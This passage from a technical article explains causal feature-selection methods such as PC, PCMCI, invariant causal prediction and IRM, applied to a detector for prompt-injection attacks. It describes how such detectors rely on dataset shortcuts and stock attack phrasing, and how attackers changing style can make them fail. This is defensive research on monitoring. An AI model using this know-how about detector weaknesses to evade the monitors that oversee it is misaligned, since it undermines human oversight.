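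**Causal sufficiency** means that no unmeasured variable influences two or more of the measured ones. This assumption fails if the source dataset affects both formatting and label but isn't recorded. The algorithm then can't condition on the source, so it treats the link between formatting and label as direct.

The tests also have to give the right answers. In their survey, Averin and colleagues consider this the most fragile requirement in practice.

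### Growing and shrinking a Markov blanket

The grow-and-shrink algorithm starts with an empty candidate set. In the growth phase, it goes through the inputs, adds any that depend on the label given the current set, and repeats this until a full pass adds nothing. In the shrink phase, it removes each member that is independent of the label given the rest of the set.

To run it on the detector example, suppose half of all texts contain an out-of-task request. Of the texts with the request, 80% are attacks and 80% are long. Of the others, 20% are attacks and 20% are long. Wording and formatting keep the percentages they had when the example was introduced. The tests make no errors, and the algorithm takes the inputs in the order $L$, $F$, $K$, $A$.

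| Phase | Input tested | Given | Result | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow, pass 1 | $L$ | nothing | dependent | $L$ |
| | $F$ | $L$ | independent | $L$ |
| | $K$ | $L$ | dependent | $L, K$ |
| | $A$ | $L, K$ | dependent | $L, K, A$ |
| Grow, pass 2 | $F$ | $L, K, A$ | dependent | $L, K, A, F$ |
| Shrink | $L$ | $K, A, F$ | independent | $K, A, F$ |
| | $K$ | $A, F$ | dependent | $K, A, F$ |
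| | $A$ | $K, F$ | dependent | $K, A, F$ |
| | $F$ | $K, A$ | dependent | $K, A, F$ |

The search first selects length because 68% of long texts are attacks, compared with 32% of short ones. It later removes length because, among texts with an out-of-task request, 80% are attacks whether they are long or short. The first pass rejects formatting because half of all texts are attacks whether or not they have it. A later pass adds it because, among texts with attack-style wording and no out-of-task request, 67% are attacks without the formatting and 27% are attacks with it.

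The result is the correct blanket, $\{A, K, F\}$. A classifier that uses all three inputs labels 82.5% of the training texts correctly, compared with 80.5% for $A$ and $K$ and 80% for $A$ alone. The set that predicts best in the training distribution therefore contains a dataset marker, and more data or better tests would not remove it. If attackers then stop using the stock phrases, so that attack-style wording appears in 10% of unformatted attacks instead of 80%, the accuracy of the three-input classifier falls to 65%, while that of $A$ alone stays at 80%.

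In the assumed graph, $A$ is the only causal driver, but the search doesn't show this because grow-and-shrink doesn't sort the blanket into parents, children and spouses (*Salesforce CausalAI Library*, 2023).

The example took nine tests. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs $p$, since the algorithm usually needs only a few passes. With Fomin's 131,072 sparse-autoencoder features, each pass would still take up to 131,072 tests. Many of these would condition on a large set if the growth phase had added many irrelevant features.

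The order of the inputs can also change the result when tests make errors. A later algorithm, IAMB, reduces this problem by using the strength of each input's association to decide which to add next. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) compares IAMB with three other blanket searches and finds that all four perform about equally well and need more tests when the graph contains cycles.

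### Adding arrows with the PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, tries to recover the whole graph, including as many arrows as the data allow. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge when it finds a conditioning set that makes the pair independent. It tries the empty set first, then sets of one variable, then two, and so on, drawn from the pair's current neighbours. It also records which set separated each pair.

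For the detector's five variables, PC starts with ten edges. Without any conditioning, $F$ is independent of $A$, $L$ and $Y$, so three edges disappear. Conditioning on $A$ separates length from both the label and the wording, and conditioning on $Y$ separates $A$ from the wording. Four edges remain:

$$L - A - Y - K - F.$$

PC then checks each path of three variables whose ends have no edge between them. $Y$ and $F$ are independent until the algorithm conditions on $K$, which happens only if both arrows point into $K$, so PC writes $Y \rightarrow K \leftarrow F$. PC thus identifies the label and the formatting as causes of the wording. If the annotators had reacted to the wording instead, the arrow between $K$ and $Y$ would be reversed. PC could distinguish the two cases because formatting would then predict the label on its own.

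But the tests can't determine whether $A$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $A$. The graphs $L \leftarrow A \rightarrow Y$ and $L \leftarrow A \leftarrow Y$ imply the same independences, so PC leaves the edge between $A$ and $Y$ without an arrow. A developer has to decide the direction from knowledge about how texts become attacks. A second cause of the label, unrelated to $A$, would also determine the direction, because two causes of the same variable become dependent given that variable.

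The same rule can mislead PC when there are hidden confounders. Suppose the unrecorded source of each text influences both its formatting and its label. PC then keeps an edge between $F$ and $Y$. Since $F$ and $A$ are unrelated, it orients the edges as $A \rightarrow Y \leftarrow F$, wrongly treating a dataset marker as a cause of the label. The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) drops the assumption of causal sufficiency. It would put an arrowhead at $Y$ but leave the other end of the edge open, meaning that either $F$ causes $Y$ or something hidden influences both. FCI needs more tests than PC, with larger conditioning sets.

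PC takes about two dozen tests for this example. For $n$ variables with at most $k$ neighbours each, *A Fast PC Algorithm with Reversed-order Pruning and A Parallelization Strategy* (2021) gives a worst case of

$$\binom{n}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n-2}{i}.$$

With 100 variables, that is about 24 million tests for $k=2$ and 355 billion for $k=5$. Most real searches need far fewer, because PC removes edges early. But 131,072 features would require 8.6 billion tests just for the round without conditioning, so PC is realistic only for a short list of candidate features.

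One wrong test result can cause other errors in the graph. If a small sample hides the link between formatting and wording, PC disconnects $F$ from the rest of the graph. It then cannot orient any edge, and the attack-style wording looks like a possible cause. The original PC can also give different graphs depending on the order of the variables. PC-stable, a modified version, prevents this by updating the list of neighbours only at the end of each round.

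### Time order in monitoring streams

A monitor that watches a service produces time series, such as hourly counts of tool errors and long prompts. If the label is whether an incident starts in a given hour and all inputs come from earlier hours, no input can be an effect of the label, so any direct causal link must run from the input to the label. Ganesh S., Beucler and colleagues (2023) used this simplification to choose inputs for tropical cyclone forecasts in *Selecting Robust Features for Machine Learning Applications Using Multidata Causal Discovery*.

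Time order can separate an event's causes from its effects only if the label's timestamp marks the event itself. If an attack begins at 10:00, causes tool errors at 10:30 and is logged at noon, the errors precede the recorded label but are still effects of the attack. A monitor trained on such a log may learn to raise the alarm after the damage has begun.

Ganesh S. and colleagues had 234 weather variables at 17 time lags, so they had 3,978 candidate inputs. PC would be impractical here, because with two conditioning variables it might have to try 7.9 million pairs for each candidate. They used a variant called PC₁, which tries only one set of each size:

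1. Remove every candidate that is independent of the target.
2. Remove every candidate that is independent of the target given the strongest remaining one.
3. Repeat with the two strongest, then the three strongest, until no larger set is available.

PC₁ can keep an irrelevant input that a different conditioning set would have removed. PCMCI adds a second stage that tests every candidate $X_{t-\tau}$ again, with the list $\widehat{\mathrm{pa}}$ of likely causes that PC₁ found for each variable:

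$$X_{t-\tau}\perp\!\!\!\perp Y_t \;\Big|\; \widehat{\mathrm{pa}}(Y_t)\setminus\{X_{t-\tau}\},\ \widehat{\mathrm{pa}}(X_{t-\tau}).$$

The last part of the condition contains the candidate's own causes, which usually include its past values. It is there because many series change slowly. Two unrelated series that both drift upwards for a week can look dependent, and a test that treats hourly values as independent observations will reject independence too often.

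A simpler precaution would be to condition on the entire recent past of every series, but this can make real links harder to detect. Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, illustrate the problem with El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that affects air temperatures in British Columbia. Over 468 months, the Pacific index has a correlation of about 0.3 with the Canadian temperature two months later, but the partial correlation given the past of both series is only 0.1. When they added an artificial series that depends on El Niño and has no effect on the Canadian temperature, the test that conditions on every series found the real link in 53% of simulations. Adding six more irrelevant series reduced this to 40%. PCMCI is designed to avoid most of this loss of detection power by conditioning on a few likely causes.

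PCMCI's second stage may not be worth running for prediction. Ganesh S. and colleagues note that strict control of false positives matters less in forecasting, and PC₁ alone did better than PCMCI on their cyclone data.

PCMCI also assumes that variables don't affect each other within a single time step and that causal relations stay the same throughout the series, as *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020) explains. A later version, PCMCI+, allows effects within a time step, which matters for hourly logs because an attack and its consequences can fall within the same hour. The assumption of constant relations is harder to defend for a monitor whose adversaries change their methods to avoid detection.

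A single deployment may have too few incidents for reliable tests. Ganesh S. and colleagues had a similar problem with individual storms. Their multidata version of PC₁ aligns the storms by the time of lowest pressure, pools their samples, and selects one set of inputs for all of them. Pooling increases the power of the tests if the storms share a causal structure.

Pooling safety data from different deployments can bring back the dataset shortcut. Suppose two deployments have equally long logs. In one, a certain formatting appears in 90% of hours and incidents occur in 20%. In the other, the figures are 10% and 2%. Within each deployment, formatting and incidents are unrelated. In the pooled data, incidents occur in 18.2% of the hours with the formatting and 3.8% of those without. An independence test would correctly detect a dependence, but the formatting only indicates which deployment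 an hour came from. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) presents a version of PCMCI+ for this situation, which adds a dummy variable for the dataset. Conditioning on that variable would remove the formatting from the selected features in this example.

### Testing features without a graph search

Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues (2023), in *DRCFS*, avoid searching through conditioning sets. Their method, doubly robust causal feature selection, asks how much the best prediction of the label changes when one feature is missing. For feature $j$, it estimates

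$$\chi_j=E\Big[\big(E[Y\mid X]-E[Y\mid X_{-j}]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $X_{-j}$ contains all features except $j$. If $\chi_j$ is zero, the feature is not a direct cause, so one test per feature is enough. In practice, the method splits the data into parts, fits a predictor with all the features and another without feature $j$, and compares them on held-out data with a paired t-test. It then corrects for the number of tests.

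"Doubly robust" refers to how it estimates these quantities. Each estimate combines two fitted models, and its bias is the product of their errors, so two 10% errors produce a bias of roughly 1%. In many applications, one good model can make up for a poor one, but here both models have the same target, the expected label given the features, so data that are hard for one to fit will probably be hard for the other.

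The method doesn't require faithfulness, and it allows cycles and hidden confounders among the features. But it has strict conditions on the label. No hidden variable may influence both the label and a feature, and the label may not cause any feature. Quinzan and colleagues show why the second condition is necessary with two models, in which $N(0,v)$ is independent noise with variance $v$:

$$X\sim N(0,1),\quad Y=X+N(0,1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y\sim N(0,2),\quad X=0.5\,Y+N(0,0.5).$$

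In the first model, $X$ causes $Y$, and in the second, $Y$ causes $X$. Both produce the same data, with a variance of 1 for $X$ and 2 for $Y$, and a covariance of 1. No algorithm can tell them apart without further information.

The detector example violates this condition, because the label influences the wording. Leaving out $A$, $K$ or $F$ changes the best prediction, and leaving out $L$ does not. DRCFS would therefore select the whole Markov blanket and report all three members as causes, including the dataset marker. (The method also assumes noise that is independent of the features, which suits a continuous harm rating better than a yes-or-no label.)

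Quinzan and colleagues report that, on four benchmark networks with known graphs, DRCFS missed no causes and had accuracies between 0.74 and 0.973. Accuracy can be high here even when selection is poor, because most candidates are not causes. The network with the best result has 222 candidates, and none of its variables has more than six direct causes, so an algorithm that selected nothing would also score at least 0.973. On another network, an accuracy of 0.833 means six wrong decisions among 36 candidates. If DRCFS missed no causes there, it selected six variables that are not causes and at most four that are.

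### What counts as a variable in a text

All of these methods take a table with one column per variable. Medical records and weather data come in roughly that form, but a prompt has to be converted into it, and the choice of columns can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

People or another language model can label each prompt for a short list of attributes, such as whether it makes an out-of-task request or addresses the agent directly. With twenty such attributes, PC is fast and its output is easy to understand. But anything missing from the list is a hidden variable. If nobody labels formatting, for example, no test can condition on it. A noisy label for $A$ would also make length look relevant again.

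Moraffah and colleagues describe a 2017 method for selecting words, which treats each word like a medical treatment. It matches documents that contain the word with documents that don't but, judging by the rest of their text, were about as likely to contain it. It then tests whether the two groups' labels differ. This can remove words that merely accompany more informative ones. It doesn't establish that a word causes the label, since attackers may choose the word because they are writing an attack.

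The raw activations that a probe reads make poor variables for a Markov blanket search. A developer can usually rotate a network's activations and adjust the next layer to undo the rotation, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but gives every column a different meaning. The search would select different columns in the two versions, and the developer would learn little about the text from either selection. In *Learning Causal Representations for Robust Domain Adaptation*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) instead learn the variables and the selection together. Their autoencoder compresses the input and sorts the resulting numbers into two groups, one that serves as the label's Markov blanket and one that it treats as irrelevant. This reduces the number of dimensions, but the blanket group can still contain effects of the label, and a developer cannot easily tell what each number represents.

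Sparse-autoencoder features are more promising because many correspond to recognisable patterns, but they still don't fit the theory neatly. The model computes them from a finished text, so changing a feature's value doesn't change whether the text is an attack. At best, a feature measures something that does, such as the out-of-task request. The features also overlap heavily. In Fomin's data, all 131,072 are functions of the same 4,096 activations, so several sets of features may predict the label equally well. If so, the Markov blanket is not unique, and the set a search returns may depend on the order of the columns.

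A feature may also fail to measure the pattern that its name suggests. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested this on a small artificial network that compresses 32 known patterns into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on those numbers and matched each pattern to the feature with the closest direction. Bal counted a pattern as recovered if the absolute cosine between the two directions was at least 0.90, and called the match "causally inert" if the feature was never active when the pattern was present.

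| Sparse autoencoder | Patterns examined | Recovered | Recovered but inert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained, artificial network | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Poorly trained, artificial network | 22 | 18 | 3 |
| Published, for GPT-2 small (minimum cosine 0.5) | 83 | 7 | 1 |

Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, that up to 77% of recovered features in a poorly trained autoencoder are inert. This comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the 22 closest matches were never active. But only one of those 17 reached the 0.90 cosine threshold, so the other 16 shouldn't count as recovered. The result for the language model GPT-2 small, one in seven matches, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%.

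The inert matches in the first two rows arose because the network had stored some patterns in pairs that point in opposite directions along the same line, and the autoencoder had learned one feature for each line. A feature can't be negative, so it responds to one pattern of the pair and never to the other. The matching ignored the sign, so both patterns counted as recovered, one of them with a cosine of 0.9998. A stricter matching rule would have classified the second pattern as not recovered. The audit is therefore better evidence against a common way of naming features than against the autoencoders.

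Such a naming error could seriously mislead causal feature selection. Suppose a developer names a column "out-of-task request" because its direction matches, but the feature is never active on such requests. A test may find no relation between the column and the label, and the developer would then conclude that out-of-task requests don't matter for detecting attacks. Bal's GPT-2 results suggest a further problem, since a single feature was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Before running a selection algorithm, a developer can check how often each named feature is active on texts that clearly contain the pattern and texts that clearly don't. This check takes one pass through the autoencoder and would have exposed every inert match in the table.

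## Choosing features that stay predictive across environments

A Markov blanket search keeps even dataset formatting if it helps predict the label in the training data. Other methods select invariant feature sets, whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment and so may also hold in a new one.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. Suppose the environments differ in many ways but nothing interferes with how the label arises from its direct causes. The distribution of the label given those causes is then the same everywhere. The set of direct causes must therefore pass a test for sameness, although other sets may pass as well. The procedure has three steps:

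1. For every subset $S$ of the inputs, test at level $\alpha$ whether the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in all environments.
2. Keep each subset for which the test does not reject sameness.
3. Return only the inputs that belong to every subset kept:

$$\hat S=\bigcap_{S\ \text{not rejected}} S .$$

For linear models, Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The first fits a regression to all environments except one and checks whether its errors on the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of the errors in each environment with those in the rest. For a yes-or-no label, they suggest comparing only the mean errors of a logistic regression. This comparison can miss a change that raises the attack rate among texts with some cue and lowers it among texts without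 the cue, because the errors cancel in the average.

The procedure comes with a guarantee. If $S^*$ is the set of direct causes, then

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The output is the intersection of all accepted subsets, so it can include a non-cause only if the test wrongly rejects $S^*$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. This guarantee holds however many subsets are tested and doesn't require faithfulness. It also holds when the test has little power, because accepting an extra subset can't add features to the intersection.

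The conditions are harder to meet. All direct causes of the label must be among the inputs. The environments may change any input, but they must not change how the label depends on its causes, including the distribution of the noise. In the basic version, no hidden variable may influence both the label and its causes. The test must also be valid for $S^*$. Shah and Peters showed that no useful test is valid for every distribution if $S^*$ contains continuous inputs. The guarantee also only limits false discoveries, so a procedure that always returned the empty set would satisfy it.

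### The detector with two datasets

The detector example has four inputs (out-of-task request $A$, attack-style wording $K$, formatting $F$ and length $L$), so there are 16 subsets to test. Suppose the attackers change their style in a second dataset, so that attack-style wording appears in 10% of unformatted attacks instead of 80%. The table shows the percentage of attacks among texts that have all the listed inputs. The last column adds a second change, in which out-of-task requests appear in 80% of texts instead of 50%.

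| Inputs | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2, new wording | Dataset 2, new wording and more requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 50 | 68 |
| $A$ | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| $L$ | 68 | 68 | 76 |
| $F$ | 50 | 50 | 68 |
| $K$ | 71 | 59 | 75 |
| $A$ and $K$ | 91 | 85 | 85 |

If only the wording changes, a perfect test rejects the eight subsets that contain $K$ and accepts the other eight. The accepted subsets include the empty set, because half of all texts are attacks in both datasets. Their intersection is therefore empty, so the procedure returns no features and doesn't find the cause, although the rejections do show that $K$ is unstable.

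If requests also become more common, the overall attack rate rises and the test rejects the empty set. It also rejects $\{L\}$, $\{F\}$ and $\{F,L\}$. The only sets it does not reject are $\{A\}$, $\{A,F\}$, $\{A,L\}$ and $\{A,F,L\}$, and their intersection is $\{A\}$. The procedure can find a cause only if that cause varies across environments.

A developer who wants a working detector could use the accepted subset that predicts best instead of the intersection. With new wording alone, that subset would be $\{A\}$. The guarantee covers only the intersection, so there is no bound on the chance that the chosen subset contains a shortcut.

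*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines a target better suited to choosing features that stay predictive. A set of inputs is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and it is a maximum invariant set if adding any other useful input would make that relation differ between environments. In one of the paper's examples, the label has two causes and one effect, and only the effect's link to the label changes between environments. The maximum invariant set contains both causes, whereas the intersection of all invariant sets is empty.

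### Why the search is hard

With $p$ inputs there are $2^p$ subsets. Twenty hand-labelled attributes require about a million tests, which a computer can do, but 4,096 activations are out of the question. Gu and colleagues proved that no shortcut through the search works in general. They consider two environments, a linear model, and exact knowledge of all variances and covariances, so that sampling error plays no part. Let $\beta^{(e,S)}$ be the best regression coefficients in environment $e$ when only the inputs in $S$ are available. The problem is to decide whether some set $S$ satisfies

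$$\beta^{(1,S)}=\beta^{(2,S)}\neq 0 .$$

Finding invariant sets is NP-hard. The proof translates a logical formula into a pair of environments so that each assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula corresponds to one invariant set. A fast algorithm would therefore solve a large class of problems that are widely believed to have no fast solution. The problem remains hard if a maximum invariant set is known to exist, or if the definition requires the whole distribution of the errors to match.

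This is a worst-case result. Data with a helpful structure may allow a fast search, but a developer can't count on having such data.

A feature can also have equal coefficients across environments when its relationship to the label changes. In another of Gu and colleagues' examples, $Y$ has variance 1 and its effect is $X_2=sY+\text{noise}$, where the noise also has variance 1 and $s$ is $1/2$ in one environment and 2 in the other. The coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is $s/(s^2+1)$, which is 0.4 in both environments, so $X_2$ passes a test for equal coefficients even though $s$ quadruples. However, the variance of the prediction error falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so a test that compares error variances, as both linear tests of Peters and colleagues do, would detect the change with enough data.

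### Replacing the search with a penalty

A subset search also needs meaningful columns, which raw activations don't provide. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, train a representation $\Phi$ of the input instead of choosing among existing columns. If $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$ and $w$ is a classifier that takes the representation as its input, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

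$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e .$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment at once. Since checking this exactly would mean solving an optimisation problem inside another, Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty in practice:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big).$$

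Here $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself and $w$ is a dummy multiplier. If scaling the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative there isn't zero and the penalty grows. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives an example in which a cause predicts the label in the same way across environments, but an effect does not. The cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the label is $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$ with noise of the same variance, and the effect is $X_2=Y+\text{noise}$ with noise of variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. An ordinary regression on both inputs gives the effect a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and gives little weight to the cause. A regression on $X_1$ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both. Invariant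 causal prediction would struggle here because the variance of the label's noise changes between environments.

For a predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ with squared error, the derivative in the penalty works out as

$$2\big[\sigma^2(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2\big].$$

This can be zero for two different values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b=0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. So the penalty vanishes at exactly two predictors, $X_1$ and the constant zero, and $X_1$ has the lower error. Training on two environments is therefore enough to select $X_1$, without comparing subsets of features.

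With more inputs the penalty leaves many more solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in a linear setting, invariance across the training environments extends to new ones if the training environments are sufficiently varied and number at least

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ the number of dimensions that the representation keeps. For the 4,096 activations in Fomin's experiments, a representation that kept half the dimensions would need 2,050 environments. With 17, the theorem covers only representations that discard at most 15 dimensions. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and Arjovsky and colleagues often found two environments to be enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations. The penalty is also non-convex, so the result of training can depend on where it starts.

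IRM's penalty has a different weakness in large models. In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) show that, under a smoothness condition, if the total training error is at most $\delta$, the squared derivative in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ is a constant for the given representation. Any predictor that fits the training data well enough therefore has a small penalty, even if it relies on shortcuts. Fomin's probes separate shuffled texts almost perfectly, so the penalty would probably have done little to stop them from using a dataset marker. Yoshida and Slavakis also report that IRM and its variants often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training in empirical studies.

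Their remedy squares the derivative for each example before averaging. It then either gives extra weight to the environment with the largest result or penalises differences between environments. They report that it outperforms earlier variants on four image datasets. But with noisy labels, the new penalty isn't zero even for the right predictor. In the example above, it equals $4\sigma^4$ in each environment for the prediction $X_1$, so it also penalises relying on the cause.

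### Softer searches

Gu and colleagues offer a compromise between the most predictive model and the invariant one. They minimise

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}E\big[(Y^{(e)}-\beta^\top X^{(e)})^2\big]+\gamma\sum_j v_j|\beta_j| ,$$

where $v_j$ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when a model includes input $j$. With $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary regression on the pooled data. As $\gamma$ grows, unstable inputs lose their weight first, and under additional conditions a large enough $\gamma$ leaves exactly the causal solution. Computing $v_j$ still involves looking at subsets, but the developer can limit their size.

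Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, sample subsets instead of searching through all of them. They describe a subset by a soft mask $s$, which gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, and score it by

$$U(s)=\bar\ell(s)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(\ell_e(s)\big),$$

where $\ell_e(s)$ is the prediction error in environment $e$ and $\bar\ell(s)$ its average. To find good masks, they first collect candidates from simpler selection methods and favour features that look stable according to invariant causal prediction. A diffusion model (a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic samples) learns what plausible masks look like. Random steps guided by this model and by $U$ then produce many masks, and the method keeps the $k$ features that rank near the top most often. Invariance thus influences the search without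 deciding it, which protects against a failed test but also gives up the coverage guarantee. The method had the best average score on all 12 tabular datasets in the paper, under shifts that the researchers constructed.

The score has a serious weakness in detecting shortcuts, because Malarkkan and colleagues train a separate predictor in each environment. Suppose a certain formatting appears in 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless texts in one dataset, and these rates are reversed in a second dataset of the same kind. A predictor trained on either dataset can reach 90% accuracy there using the formatting. The average error is low and its variance across the datasets is zero, so the formatting scores as an excellent, stable feature under $U$. A single predictor shared by both datasets would reveal the reversal.

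### Reading instability from a trained model

A developer may already have a trained classifier and want to know which of its inputs are unstable. Fomin's retention metric addresses this by retraining a probe without each dataset in turn. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a check that needs no retraining. It takes one environment as a reference and measures how much the model's output $f$ changes when feature $j$ takes a random value from the reference:

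$$C_j(e)=E\,\big|f(x_{-j},x_j^{\mathrm{ref}})-f(x)\big| ,\qquad \mathrm{NSR}_j=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_e\,[C_j(e)]}{\big(\mathrm{mean}_e\,[C_j(e)]\big)^2} .$$

A normalised sensitivity ratio (NSR) of zero means that the model is equally sensitive to the feature in every environment, which the method treats as a sign that the feature is causal.

For a linear model with weight $w_j$, the output changes by $|w_j|$ times the change in the feature, so the weight cancels in the ratio. Vlontzos and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the check detects a shortcut even if the model gives it little weight. But for a linear probe, the ratio then measures only how the feature's distribution shifts between environments and doesn't use the label.

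This works if the environments change the distribution of the shortcuts but not of the causes, an assumption Vlontzos and colleagues state explicitly. The assumption could easily fail for prompts. Suppose out-of-task requests appear in 20% of texts in the reference dataset, 50% in a second and 80% in a third. A random replacement changes the value of $A$ in 50% of cases in the second dataset and 68% in the third, so the ratio is about 0.02. Suppose also that a certain formatting appears in half the texts of every dataset but marks attacks in one and harmless texts in another. Its ratio is zero, so the check would flag out-of-task requests, which are the cause, and fail to flag the formatting, which is the shortcut. Even the paper's test on bicycle rentals departs from the assumption, because it lists temperature as a true cause and the average temperature shifts by 6 to 9 °C between environments.

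The ratio also fails in some cases where the assumption holds. It is zero for every feature if there are only two environments, or if all the other environments differ from the reference environment by the same amount. For small shifts, the ratio shrinks with the fourth power of the shift, so halving the shift reduces the ratio to a sixteenth.

### Environments that are too alike

If two environments have the same distribution, every subset passes the invariance test, so randomly splitting one dataset in two doesn't help. Small differences help little. Rejecting the set $\{K\}$ with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 100 texts from each dataset when the share of unformatted attacks with attack-style wording falls from 80% to 10%, but about 12,000 from each when it falls only to 75%.

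When the training environments are too similar for a shortcut's predictive power to vary, invariant causal prediction accepts too many subsets of inputs. It returns only the inputs that all accepted subsets share, so it returns few or none. IRM and the other methods that trade accuracy against stability keep the shortcut, because there is no instability to penalise.

Developers might try to create more varied environments by splitting one dataset according to some property of the texts. Peters and colleagues show that this preserves the guarantee if the property is not downstream of the label. Splitting by attack-style wording would break the guarantee. Among texts with an out-of-task request in the example's first dataset, 91% of those with the wording are attacks, compared with 48% of those without it, so the test would reject the true cause.

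### Cues that never change in training

Varied environments don't help with a cue whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) explicitly makes the necessary assumption that every mechanism that could change in deployment differs between at least two training environments. Nobody can verify this from the training data. If the attacks in every dataset use the same stock phrases, the wording seems to predict the label as stably as the content of the request does. A method that picks the most predictive invariant set will then select the whole Markov blanket, including those phrases, and lose accuracy when attackers stop using them.

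Invariant causal prediction is safer here because it would leave out the wording as long as $\{A\}$ passes the test. If the data has no column for $A$, the method has no set of direct causes to test, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Liu and colleagues also question whether keeping every stable input is best. Their predictors calculate what the label would be if someone had set a changeable input by hand, which removes the changeable mechanism from the prediction without simply discarding the input. In a small example with yes-or-no variables, adding a stable input to such a predictor increased its worst-case error.

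### Datasets with only one class

Eleven of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main comparison contain only malicious or only harmless texts, and invariance tests can't use such datasets as environments. In a wholly malicious dataset, all texts are attacks whether or not they contain an out-of-task request, and in a wholly harmless dataset, none are. The test therefore rejects $\{A\}$, even though the way requests make a text malicious hasn't changed.

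A dataset marker can also pass the invariance test, because the test compares the label only at input values that occur in both environments, and a marker that identifies its dataset has no such values. IRM has a similar problem. A model that recognises the source of a single-class dataset can predict its labels with almost no error, which also keeps IRM's penalty small.

The underlying reason is that someone chose these texts by their label, whereas the theory allows environments to differ only in ways that leave the label's mechanism unchanged. Choosing texts by label also distorts datasets that contain both classes. In the example, if a developer samples texts so that 95% are malicious, the attack rate among texts with an out-of-task request rises from 80% to 99%. Weighting the two classes equally brings the rate back to 80%, provided that the attacks and the harmless texts are each representative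 of their class. Weighting cannot correct a dataset that lacks one class.

A developer could merge a malicious dataset with a harmless one to form an environment that contains both classes. Within that environment, any feature that identifies the source dataset predicts the label perfectly. Another merged environment can show that such a feature is unreliable only if the feature also occurs there with a different relation to the label. This might work for a common format such as e-mail, but not for a template that only one dataset uses.

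With single-class datasets, a developer can still make a comparison in the opposite direction by checking whether a feature has the same distribution in all the malicious datasets. This tests whether the feature is independent of the source given the label. As with low retention, a difference may also mean that the datasets contain different kinds of attack.

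## When dropping non-causal features should help

Even if a selection method returns exactly the direct causes of the label, a classifier that uses only those features loses whatever the other inputs could have added. Dropping the other inputs helps overall only if better performance when conditions change makes up for that loss. That depends on how far conditions can change and on whether the causes are among the inputs at all.

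### The worst-case argument

The argument for keeping only causal features concerns a predictor's worst-case error across the environments it might meet. It assumes that the inputs include every direct cause of the label and that these causes always produce the label in the same way, while everything else can change without limit. In particular, it assumes that for every environment $e$ there is another, $e'$, where the causes have the same distribution but all other inputs are replaced with pure noise.

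Let $R_e(f)$ be the average squared error of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, and let $f_c$ predict the average label given the causes. In $e'$ the other inputs carry no information, so no predictor beats $f_c$ there. And $f_c$ has the same error in $e'$ as in $e$, because it ignores everything that differs between them. Therefore

$$R_{e'}(f)\;\ge\;R_{e'}(f_c)\;=\;R_e(f_c).$$

The causes-only predictor is minimax, meaning that its largest error across environments is no larger than the largest error of any other predictor.

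In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla and Schölkopf (2015) prove that predicting from an invariant feature set is optimal in an adversarial setting if the developer has no examples from the new task. Liu and colleagues explain that such proofs work because an opponent can construct a distribution in which any other set of inputs does worse.

A small linear model shows the size of the effect. Let $A$ be the strength of an out-of-task request, $Y$ how malicious the text is, and $K$ the amount of attack-style wording:

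$$Y=A+N_Y,\qquad K=aY+N_K,$$

where $A$, $N_Y$ and $N_K$ are independent standard normal variables. The number $a$ describes how strongly malice shows in the wording. In training $a=1$, and ordinary regression on both inputs gives the predictor $(A+K)/2$. Its error on a text is

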